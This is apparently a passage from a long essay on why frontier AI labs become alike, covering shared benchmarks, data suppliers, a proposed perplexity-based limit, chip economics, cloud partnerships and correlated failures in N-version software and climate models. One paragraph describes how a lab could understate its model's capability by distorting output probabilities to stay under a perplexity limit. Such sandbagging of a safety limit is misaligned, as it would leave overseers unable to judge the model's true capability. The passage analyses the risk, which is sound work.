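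Testers who use the same benchmark still have to decide how to score it. Anthropic's safeguards caused Claude Fable 5 to pass some questions, mostly about science, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in the score, while another tester, Vals AI, published scores both with and without them. Two testers could therefore correctly report different results for the same model on the same questions.

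A lab could use shared benchmarks to prove its claims while choosing its research on other grounds. Private tests like Moonshot's help because rivals can't optimize for them. The hard part is giving a project time when it does badly on the benchmarks whose results customers read.

### Who sells the training tasks

Reinforcement learning needs a supply of tasks and a way to grade them. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of domains. Few labs employ experts in that many fields, so labs buy some of the material from outside suppliers. These suppliers hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write questions, reference answers and marking schemes. They also build environments, which are simulated workplaces or websites where a model can practise. An environment might consist of a copy of an online shop, an instruction to buy a particular pair of socks, and a program that checks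 the order.

A few suppliers serve several frontier labs. In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that Surge AI had worked with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and that Mercor had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It also cited a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

Shared suppliers can make labs alike in several ways. If a supplier sells the same environment to three labs, their models practise the same tasks and get rewards from the same grader. If the grader accepts a bad answer, all three models may learn to give it. Even when each lab orders its own tasks, the supplier may use the same experts and instructions for all of them, so the models learn one group's idea of a good legal memo. The supplier also knows what each lab is ordering, and its staff can tell a new customer that demand for, say, spreadsheet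 tasks is growing without revealing any secrets.

The strength of these effects depends on the suppliers' contracts, which are mostly confidential. A lab that pays for exclusive tasks and writes its own marking schemes may get little more than labour from the supplier.

The labs take the risk of leaks seriously. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest data suppliers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Meta's competitors worried that their orders would reveal their research priorities to Meta. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, though it had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, which laid off about 14% of its staff in July.

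Google and OpenAI objected to depending on a data supplier that Meta, a competitor, partly owned, but not to sharing a supplier with Meta. Leaving that supplier probably did little to separate the labs, because Surge, another supplier, had worked with all three.

Some data suppliers also help write the tests. Scale and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety created Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions that Artificial Analysis includes in its index. A supplier that does both can influence what models are trained on and how the public judges them.

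### Perplexity as a common limit

In late 2026, the labs' leaders began to argue about using a common measure to decide when to slow down. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Following an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

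Perplexity is another way of expressing the −log p penalty that labs use in pretraining:

perplexity = e^(average penalty per token)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its average penalty is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity can be measured without human graders, and it falls fairly predictably as labs add data and computing power, so a lab could estimate when it would reach a limit.

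Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who led a 2020 study of how perplexity falls as models grow, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

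Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more training after pretraining, which raised its score on Moonshot's coding test from about 56% to 61%. Both models come from the same pretrained model, so a limit on the perplexity of pretrained models would apply equally to both. A lab close to the limit could stop improving its pretraining and use its computing power for reinforcement learning instead. Measuring the finished model's perplexity might not help, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at solving problems but worse at predicting ordinary text.

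A lab might also game the measure by making its model look worse than it is to stay under a limit. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8. If the lab adjusted the output to show 0.4 and spread the rest thinly over many other tokens, the model would still rank the same token first, but its perplexity on that token would double from 1.25 to 2.5. Labs also split text into tokens differently, which makes perplexities hard to compare. If two models have the same total penalty of 20 on a sentence, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 20, their perplexities are about 7.4 and 2.7. Labs could solve the comparison problem by dividing the penalty by the number of characters instead of tokens.

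A binding limit would probably influence research more than any leaderboard, since a lab can ignore a low ranking if its customers are happy. If Kaplan is right, all the labs would shift towards reinforcement learning together. But Sutskever thinks reinforcement learning is the stage where their models start to differ, so the models could become less similar even as the labs' priorities converge.

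## What shared chips, cloud providers and investors rule out

Benchmarks influence which methods a lab wants to try, but it can afford only those that run well enough on its chips. If a new method runs ten times slower than it should on those chips, a full-size test costs ten times as much, and few managers would approve it. The labs get their computing power from the same few companies, so they may all drop the same methods without discussing them.

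### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) introduced the title term for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of its day, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks lost that lottery for a long time. Researchers had most of the techniques behind deep learning by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were slow at multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which is most of the work in a neural network. Progress sped up only after researchers repurposed GPUs, which companies had developed for video games and film graphics. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

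Hooker also cites a more recent example from a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard. Capsule networks are an unusual design for image recognition, meant to better handle rotated objects and the way parts form a whole. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's TPUs, because those chips specialise in matrix multiplication.

Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether such an idea would have succeeded on different chips. Capsule networks may simply not be very good. The history of neural networks is better evidence, because they succeeded once GPUs made it practical to test them properly. It suggests that unsuitable hardware can hold back a good idea for decades.

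Chip companies have little reason to correct this. Hooker cites estimates that a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and paid off only if people used it for more than three years. Designers therefore optimise chips for methods that customers already use, which makes those methods even cheaper. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could entrench Transformers at the expense of text diffusion, in which a model drafts many tokens at once and then refines them.

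*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful. It recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would also give manufacturers a market for them. That is realistic for Google, which designs its own chips, but a small lab would depend on another company to build the chip it needs.

### Operations per byte

A chip can only calculate with numbers it has fetched from memory, and fetching is slow. How well a method suits a chip therefore depends a lot on how many operations the method does per byte moved.

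Suppose a chip multiplies two n-by-n matrices. The result has n² entries, and each takes n multiplications and about n additions, so the total is 2n³ operations. The chip reads two matrices and writes one. At 16-bit precision every number takes up two bytes, so it moves 3 × n² × 2 = 6n² bytes, if it moves each number only once. That gives

2n³ / 6n² = n/3 operations per byte

Multiplying one n-by-n matrix by a single vector (a list of n numbers) takes only 2n² operations, but the chip still has to read the whole matrix, which is 2n² bytes. It therefore does about one operation per byte, however large the matrix is.

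Nvidia's B200 can do about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read about 8 trillion bytes a second, so it needs about 280 operations per byte to use its full arithmetic capacity. Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns each provides about 2,700. But when the chip multiplies one of those matrices by a vector, it spends about 17 microseconds reading the matrix and 0.06 microseconds calculating, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

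The remedy is to apply the matrix to many vectors at once. With b vectors, the chip does about b operations per byte, as long as b is much smaller than n, so it needs roughly 300 vectors to stay busy. Pope explained to Patel that this is why labs serve users in batches.

It also helps explain the success of the Transformer. During training, a Transformer processes thousands of tokens of a text at once, so most of its work is large matrix multiplications. The recurrent networks that came before it read a text one token at a time, and each step needs the result of the previous one. A lab can train them on many texts in parallel, but a text of 10,000 tokens still takes 10,000 steps in a row.

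The same arithmetic gives less reason to worry about text diffusion. A diffusion model works on many tokens at once, which suits these chips. If it is at a disadvantage, the more likely cause is software that engineers have spent years tuning for models that write one token at a time.

One weakness of transformers is that they have to read back the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens when writing an answer. Batching doesn't help because every user's text is different. DeepSeek's compressed attention reduces the amount they have to read.

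### How DeepSeek fitted a model to its chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia altered to comply with US export rules. H800s in the same machine exchange data at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek designed the model around this slower connection.

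V3's 256 experts don't fit on one chip. Zhao and colleagues describe spreading them across eight machines with eight chips each, so every machine holds 32 experts. The system has to send each token to its eight chosen experts, wherever they are. Even the slowed-down connection inside a machine carries about 160 gigabytes a second in practice, about four times the 40 that the network between machines carries.

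If a token's eight experts are on eight different machines, the system has to send the token over the slow network eight times. If several of the experts are on the same machine, the system can send the token there once and copy it to the right chips over the fast connection. DeepSeek therefore limited the router to experts on at most four machines, so the system sends each token over the slow network at most four times, which halves the maximum sending time.

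This limit rules out about 83% of the possible sets of eight experts, because they would be spread over more than four machines. A router that chose experts at random would send each token to 5.3 machines on average, so the limit saves at least a quarter of the slow traffic. But the router sometimes can't use the eight experts it scored highest. Training presumably makes up for some of this, since the experts learn under the same restriction.

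DeepSeek invented a number format called LogFMT, which spaces the available values more evenly on a logarithmic scale. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, an 8-bit version gave better accuracy than the two standard 8-bit formats. DeepSeek also dropped this method, because the H800 converts numbers to and from the format slowly, which could add 50–100% to the overhead. This is a clearer case of the hardware lottery than capsule networks, because the team that measured the benefit also gave the chip as the reason for its decision.

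A lab with faster connections between its chips would have less reason to care which machine an expert is on. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the network alone would limit V3 to about 67 tokens a second for each user. On Nvidia's GB200 system, which connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes a second, the theoretical limit is about 1,200.

Yet labs that weren't under the same restrictions, including Mistral, adopted the overall design of V3, which DeepSeek had fitted to one chip. The shortage gave DeepSeek a reason to look for efficiencies that other labs also wanted.

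### Who supplies and funds the labs

Anthropic's ties are the best documented because the company had to describe them in its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic has described Amazon as its primary cloud provider and training partner.

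Amazon, Google and Microsoft each rent computing power to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. In 2026, Anthropic also made deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX, which owns xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Anthropic buys chips from Nvidia, which Fortune (2026) reports is another of its investors.

These commitments are hard to get out of. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, based on an amended filing in November. $70.7 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September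 2026. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year at that rate.

Anthropic's revenue is growing quickly, so it may have no trouble paying, but with such large bills it needs its next model to sell. It can run many small experiments, but it would find it hard to stop improving Claude for two years while it developed something unrelated. It also has to spend the money on particular chips in particular data centres, so if a new method needed different machines, Anthropic would have to pay for both.

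Investors can add to this pressure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Such targets favour methods that are sure to produce a saleable model soon, though they don't dictate an architecture. The investors have less formal power than their spending suggests. Amazon's stake can't exceed 12%, and at the time of the FTC study described below, Amazon's and Google's shares carried no votes.

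Anthropic is trying to become less dependent on its rivals. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will secure land, power and buildings and run data centres for Anthropic, which will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years. This may reduce its dependence on cloud companies more than its dependence on chip designers. The largest source of financing, at up to $42 billion, is Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs.

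Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and had invested about $13.75 billion in the company by October 2024. A year later, the two companies announced that Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply new computing capacity. Within a week, OpenAI had agreed to spend $38 billion with Amazon, mostly to use Nvidia chips. Amazon now supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in both.

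Google is the least dependent on others of the leading labs, because it trains Gemini on its own TPUs in its own data centres and can pay for them with advertising revenue. SpaceX also owns its data centres, but they run on Nvidia GPUs.

### What a cloud partner can see

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports the staff's findings. The documents only go up to September 2024, and the published version leaves out which company did what.

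The cloud companies could learn a lot about how their partners built models. More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code. At least one partnership let engineers from one company work inside the other, and one of the firms called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them, which is distillation with the partner's cooperation.

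An engineer working at a partner company can pass on much more than one who changes jobs, because the contract may allow it. OpenAI and Anthropic gave such access to competitors that were also paying for their computers, and would probably have refused it to an ordinary competitor.

The cloud companies let their partners test and comment on future AI chips, so OpenAI and Anthropic influenced what Microsoft, Amazon and Google built. If Amazon improves Trainium to suit Claude and then rents it to other labs, those labs get a chip that favours methods like Anthropic's. One cloud company saw its partnership as a way to ensure that a major lab didn't train only on a competitor's chips.

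A partnership could even reduce the number of separate efforts to develop models. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on developing their own models when they had already invested in a partner's. Another company, by contrast, described its partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive.

Leaving a supplier takes time. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. A lab that also changes chips has to rewrite the software that communicates directly with the chips, because Nvidia and Amazon each provide software that works only on their own.

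Close access doesn't guarantee that a cloud company can match its partner. Amazon has been Anthropic's main partner for years, yet its Ergo model was about six months behind the best closed models in December 2026. Outsiders don't know how much of Anthropic's technology Amazon was allowed to use, so this is only weak evidence that such access is unimportant.

It isn't clear what regulators will do about these arrangements. The FTC staff did not decide whether any company had broken the law, and the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the study's significance uncertain under the Trump administration. In March 2025, Britain's competition authority concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, and closed its inquiry. Forlini reports, however, that Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its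 business and put their own computing needs first.

### Do different chips lead to different methods?

Google has used its own chips for about a decade, but its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a mixture-of-experts Transformer, the same broad design that other labs run on Nvidia's GPUs. If shared chips made labs alike, we would expect Google's methods to be the most unusual.

One reason is that the chips differ less than their names suggest. The table uses the manufacturers' published figures for 16-bit arithmetic.

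| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Trillion bytes a second | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia B200** | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 |
| **Google Ironwood (a TPU)** | 2,307 | 7.37 | 313 |
| **Amazon Trainium2** | 667 | 2.9 | 230 |
| **Huawei Ascend 910C** | 752 | 3.2 | 235 |

All four chips need a few hundred operations per byte, so they favour large matrix multiplications and leave most of their capacity unused on single vectors. A lab that moves from Nvidia to Google or Huawei gets different software and different connections between chips, but has much the same choice of architectures.

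This doesn't settle whether physics or the hardware lottery is responsible, because all four companies designed their chips for customers who were already training neural networks. Someone would have to build a very different machine to find out, and the methods it suited would then need years of work to catch up.

Anthropic is harder to assess because it hasn't published Claude's architecture, but using several kinds of chip may narrow its design choices. Its software assigns each job to a suitable chip, which keeps costs down and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. This works best if Claude runs well on all of them, so a feature that was fast on TPUs but slow on Trainium would reduce those benefits. A lab that uses only one kind of chip can accept such a feature, and Google's planned "Frozen" chip would take that specialization further.

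Chinese labs have had more reason to leave Nvidia. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia for training while using Huawei's chips to run the model. Huawei itself succeeded with Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model that it trained on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips and described in a May 2025 paper.

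Huawei's engineers used simulations to find a design that suited those chips. They ended up with 256 experts, of which the router picks eight for each token, and with DeepSeek's compressed attention. The result was very close to DeepSeek V3, even though the chip was different. The engineers had obviously read DeepSeek's papers, so the similarity doesn't prove that physical constraints led them to this design. But it does show that a change of chip wasn't enough to produce a different architecture.

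Hardware doesn't explain the difference in attention methods either. Chinese labs have fewer chips and so more reason to save memory, which may be why so many of them adopted DeepSeek's compression. But Mistral adopted it too, and American labs save memory in another way.

State-space models show how an alternative can survive. Instead of storing keys and values for every token, a state-space model keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it as it reads. In simplified form, the update is

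new summary = A × old summary + B × new token

where A controls how much the model remembers and B how much it takes in. The summary takes up the same amount of memory after a million tokens as after a hundred. The drawback is that each update depends on the previous one, as in a recurrent network.

Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced the best-known version, Mamba, in 2023. It needed special code and made little use of the parts of a GPU that multiply matrices. In Mamba-2, a year later, they simplified the matrix A to suit the chip, which could then process a whole block of tokens with matrix multiplications. This made the core of the model two to eight times as fast.

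Zhao and colleagues mention Mamba-2 as a possible way to reduce the computation needed to process very long texts. Models built entirely from such layers have not replaced Transformers, partly because a fixed-size summary can't hold every detail of a long text. But developers now combine these layers with attention. IBM's Granite 4.0, from October 2025, has nine Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, and Nvidia has released its own hybrids. Moonshot and Z.ai use linear attention, which is closely related to Mamba-2.

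The hardware lottery therefore looks weaker for language models than it was for early neural networks. An alternative can survive if its designers can express it as large matrix multiplications, and if it can replace some of a Transformer's layers without replacing all of them. Ideas that don't meet these conditions would have a much harder time, and because labs rarely try them at full size, nobody knows how many of them are good.

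### The November 2026 chip rule

US law may now separate Chinese labs' computers from American ones more thoroughly than the labs would choose. The United States already required licences to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their offices in other countries, as the export-control agency BIS (2026) confirmed in May. But a Chinese lab could rent time on such chips in someone else's data centre, in Malaysia for example. When BIS announced a new rule in November, it said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

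The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other places on a US list. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

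An H100 counts as about 989 × 16, or 15,800 units, so a data centre reaches the threshold with about 760 of them. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed, so DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have been at 2.7 times the threshold. A data centre with B200s would need only about 330. Owners can't avoid the rule by splitting chips between sites, because data centres that work together as a single system are counted together.

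Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to new chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American companies.

The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). A lab without remote access would have to rely on the chips it has in China or move more of its work to domestic ones like Huawei's.

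Using Nvidia's H800 or Huawei's Ascend chips could make a Chinese lab's methods more distinctive, at least in the details. The H800's slow connections led DeepSeek to restrict its router, and a lab working with Ascend chips would run into other limits. If Chinese labs buy mostly Huawei's chips for several years, Huawei will have a reason to design its next chips around their needs. American and Chinese chips could then start to favour different methods, which they don't do yet.

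But the rule doesn't stop Chinese and American researchers from reading each other's papers and inspecting open weights. A chip shortage also makes distillation more attractive, because it saves computing power. So a Chinese lab could end up with its own chips and its own way of training on them, while its models learn more of their answers, including wrong ones, from Claude or GPT.

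## What happens when teams work without contact

The November chip rule may make American and Chinese labs' computers more different, but every frontier lab still knows roughly what the others are doing. Evidence about the effects of isolation therefore has to come from other teams. Software engineers ran the cleanest test in the 1980s, when they wanted to know whether using several separately written programs could protect an aircraft or a nuclear reactor from a mistake in any one of them.

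In N-version programming, several teams working without contact write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. With only two versions, the computer can still detect when they disagree. Airbus used two versions to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Writing the same program several times is expensive, so few companies did it unless lives depended on the program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are now trying it again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

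The technique works best if teams that don't talk to each other also don't make the same mistakes.

### Twenty-seven programs

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read a set of radar points, check fifteen geometrical conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any books they liked but could not discuss the work with each other, and the two campuses were 3,000 miles apart.

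Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. They estimated that the million tests represented about twenty years of use, if something unusual appeared on the radar every ten minutes.

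Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, about ten times the predicted number and about 100 standard deviations above it. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Having the same teachers can't explain why the programs failed together, because many of the joint failures involved programs from both universities. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

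Some students had misunderstood the same piece of mathematics. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot to check for 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four other programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but sometimes gave the wrong result because of rounding.

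About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and the students named surprisingly similar parts when asked what had given them trouble. Another possibility is that compilers and testing catch most random slips, so the faults that remain are mainly common misconceptions. The second explanation could also apply to AI. Labs fix many of the failures they find in testing, so those that remain may be mostly ones nobody thought to test for.

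Yet the programs differed in structure, algorithms and length, according to Knight and Leveson. Working separately led the students to different methods, but it did not make their errors independent. Keeping them apart would have helped a manager looking for new ideas, but it would have helped less than expected if the goal was for each program to catch the others' mistakes.

That manager would still have gained a lot. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in a million tests, while a majority vote among three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in their research review, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

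### The critics

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They thought Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. After almost five years, Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

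They replied that their programs failed less often than those in UCLA's own experiments, at least where failure rates had been published. In one of those experiments, programs failed on 27% of inputs, although its designers may have chosen difficult cases. Experience didn't seem to do much to prevent shared failures. A student in California with more than ten years of professional programming experience and a student in Virginia with none wrote programs with faults that caused failures on the same inputs.

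The critics also said that a newer UCLA experiment had different results. Among 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this was the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not tested whether the failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, did test this with 20 programs from four universities, and found that the failures were not independent.

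Avizienis also thought the missile problem was too small to leave much room for diversity, since its specification was only six pages long. UCLA's was 64 pages. Knight and Leveson answered that theirs was short because it left out how to solve the problem, while UCLA's prescribed many of the algorithms. This is relevant to AI labs because a very detailed common goal can make separate teams alike even if they never meet.

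Another objection was that a vote gives a wrong answer only if most programs make the same mistake. If three programs give three different wrong answers, the computer can at least detect that something has gone wrong. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure because the system would not have done its job. That is reasonable for an interceptor, which can't wait. But the hospital in the first section could ask a doctor whenever two models disagreed, so different wrong answers would be much less dangerous there than identical ones.

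The reply answers most of the objections well, but the experiment has limits that Knight and Leveson admitted. It used one small problem, and they did not know whether the result would hold for other problems. It also isolated the students only from each other. They had the same specification, wrote in the same programming language and could learn geometry from the same textbooks. The students are therefore a better model for AI labs than completely isolated teams would be, because labs that stopped talking to each other would still train on much of the same internet text.

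The factor of ten does not carry over to AI models, however. Two systems can't fail together more often than either fails alone, so if each fails with probability p, joint failures can be at most 1/p times as frequent as independence predicts. That limit is about 1,400 for programs that fail 0.07% of the time, but 3.3 for models that get 30% of a difficult benchmark wrong. Even models with identical errors would then show a smaller ratio than the students' programs did.

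### Why separate teams fail together

As the earlier example with easy and hard cases showed, systems can fail together more often than independence predicts, even when none has copied another. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA worked out the general rule in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They consider all the programs that teams might write for a given job. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is.

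Two teams that work separately are like two independent draws from this population. On a particular input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall chance of a joint failure, one averages this over all the inputs the programs will meet. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

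The first term is the joint failure rate we would expect if errors were independent. The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. When it is positive, the two programs fail together more often than independent ones would, however carefully the managers keep the teams apart.

Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy and defeat 0.1% of programs, while the other 10% are hard and defeat 10% of programs. A program's average failure rate is

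0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

or about 1.1%. Squaring this gives about 0.00012, or one joint failure in 8,400 inputs. But the true chance is

0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0010

or one in 1,000, which is about 8 times as high. If the first program has failed, there is a 92% chance that the input was a hard one. The second program's chance of failing on it therefore rises from 1.1% to 9.2%, even though neither program had any influence on the other.

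This can cause large errors in reliability estimates. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs make no program fail, and even the hardest inputs make only 10% of programs fail. An engineer who assumed that the programs fail independently would conclude that a vote among five of them fails less than once in a billion inputs. Achieving that rate would actually take seventeen programs.

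Adding programs can even do harm. If 60% of programs fail on a certain input, a majority vote of three has a 65% chance of getting it wrong, and the chance approaches 100% as more programs are added. Asking more labs' models would likewise do harm on questions that most of them get wrong, because the false answer would seem better supported.

θ(x) depends on who writes the programs as well as on the input, so a supporter of the common-problem explanation can't take this evidence as proof that the task itself causes the joint failures. Littlewood and colleagues note that a different way of developing software would make different inputs difficult. Programs written by surveyors, for example, might rarely fail on the case of three points in a line. For language models, a question could be difficult because it requires long reasoning, or because most web pages on the subject repeat the same mistake.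 Eckhardt and Lee's formula doesn't distinguish between these causes, so a high rate of joint failure can't show which is responsible.

### Making the teams work differently

If people who work in the same way find the same things difficult, a manager can do more than separate them. One team could use a different programming language, for example, or a different way of testing. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θA and θB, and the formula becomes

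P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Programs written with two such methods would fail together less often than programs that fail independently.

In the previous example, suppose method A still fails on 10% of its hard tenth of the inputs and on 0.1% of the rest. Method B has the same failure rates, but a different tenth of the inputs is hard for it. Each method still fails 1.1% of the time on average, but the two now rarely fail together.

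| Two programs, each failing on 1.1% of inputs | Both fail |
|---|---|
| **Same inputs are hard for both** | Once in 1,000 |
| **Independent errors** | Once in 8,400 |
| **Different inputs are hard for each** | Once in 48,000 |

Nobody knows how often real methods are this complementary. Littlewood and colleagues report that the covariance was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in another experiment, though they call that case rather contrived. Different methods can still be useful without a negative covariance. As long as the methods are equally reliable and their difficult inputs aren't exactly the same, a pair of programs written with different methods should fail together less often than a pair written with the same one.

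If one method is much worse than the other, the extra failures can outweigh the benefit of diversity. A majority vote among different methods can also fail more often than a vote among programs that all use the same method. Suppose three equally common types of input make up 3% of the total. Method A always fails on types 1 and 2, B on types 2 and 3, and C on types 1 and 3. Each method fails 2% of the time, but on each of these inputs two of the three are wrong, so a majority vote fails 3% of the time. Three programs written with method A would fail only 2% of the time.

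Isolating teams can also make mistakes harder to catch. Airbus required different development methods for the A320's flight-control programs, but Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, who catch mistakes in the requirements by talking to each other. Similarly, keeping AI labs apart might prevent one lab's misconception from spreading, but it could also stop a lab from warning the others about a fault it had found.

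For AI labs, Littlewood and Miller's result suggests that changing the data or the training method may reduce correlated errors more than cutting off communication would. Two labs that never spoke but used the same recipe would be in the situation Eckhardt and Lee modeled, and their errors might be more correlated than those of two labs that talked every day but deliberately trained on different material. The formula doesn't show which differences would help, though. Two models with different architectures could still be likely to fail on exactly the same questions.

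### Climate models

The software teams had no contact, but most real institutions have some. Climate science is closer to the AI industry in this respect. A few dozen research centres build computer models of the atmosphere and oceans, and they share ideas, staff and code. Reports that average the models' predictions usually treat each model as independent of the others.

*Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) traced how the climate models of that generation were related. Most were closely tied to their own predecessors, and some shared ideas and code with other models. *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma et al., 2023) sorted models into 12 main families by their code. Models in the same family often had similar climate properties, and weighting models by family partly reconciled differences between two generations of models. The number of differently named models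 was therefore a poor guide to how many were independent.

In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) used the errors of 24 climate models to estimate how many of the models were effectively independent. They compared each model's simulation of the climate from 1979 to 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and surface temperature. This gave them maps of where each model was wrong and by how much, and the maps looked alike. For rainfall, even the most unusual model's map had a correlation of 0.52 with the average of all 24 maps, and the most typical model's had a correlation of 0.81.

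After removing the shared part of the errors, Pennell and Reichler found that the 24 models contained about as much information as 7.5 independent models by one method and 9 by another. A twenty-fifth model would have added only 1–1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models had been independent. When they left the shared errors in, one of the methods gave the equivalent of only three to four independent models.

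The lower figure matters more to someone who wants to know the actual climate, because averaging the models doesn't remove the error they share, just as averaging doesn't remove the ten-gram error shared by the kitchen scales in the first section.

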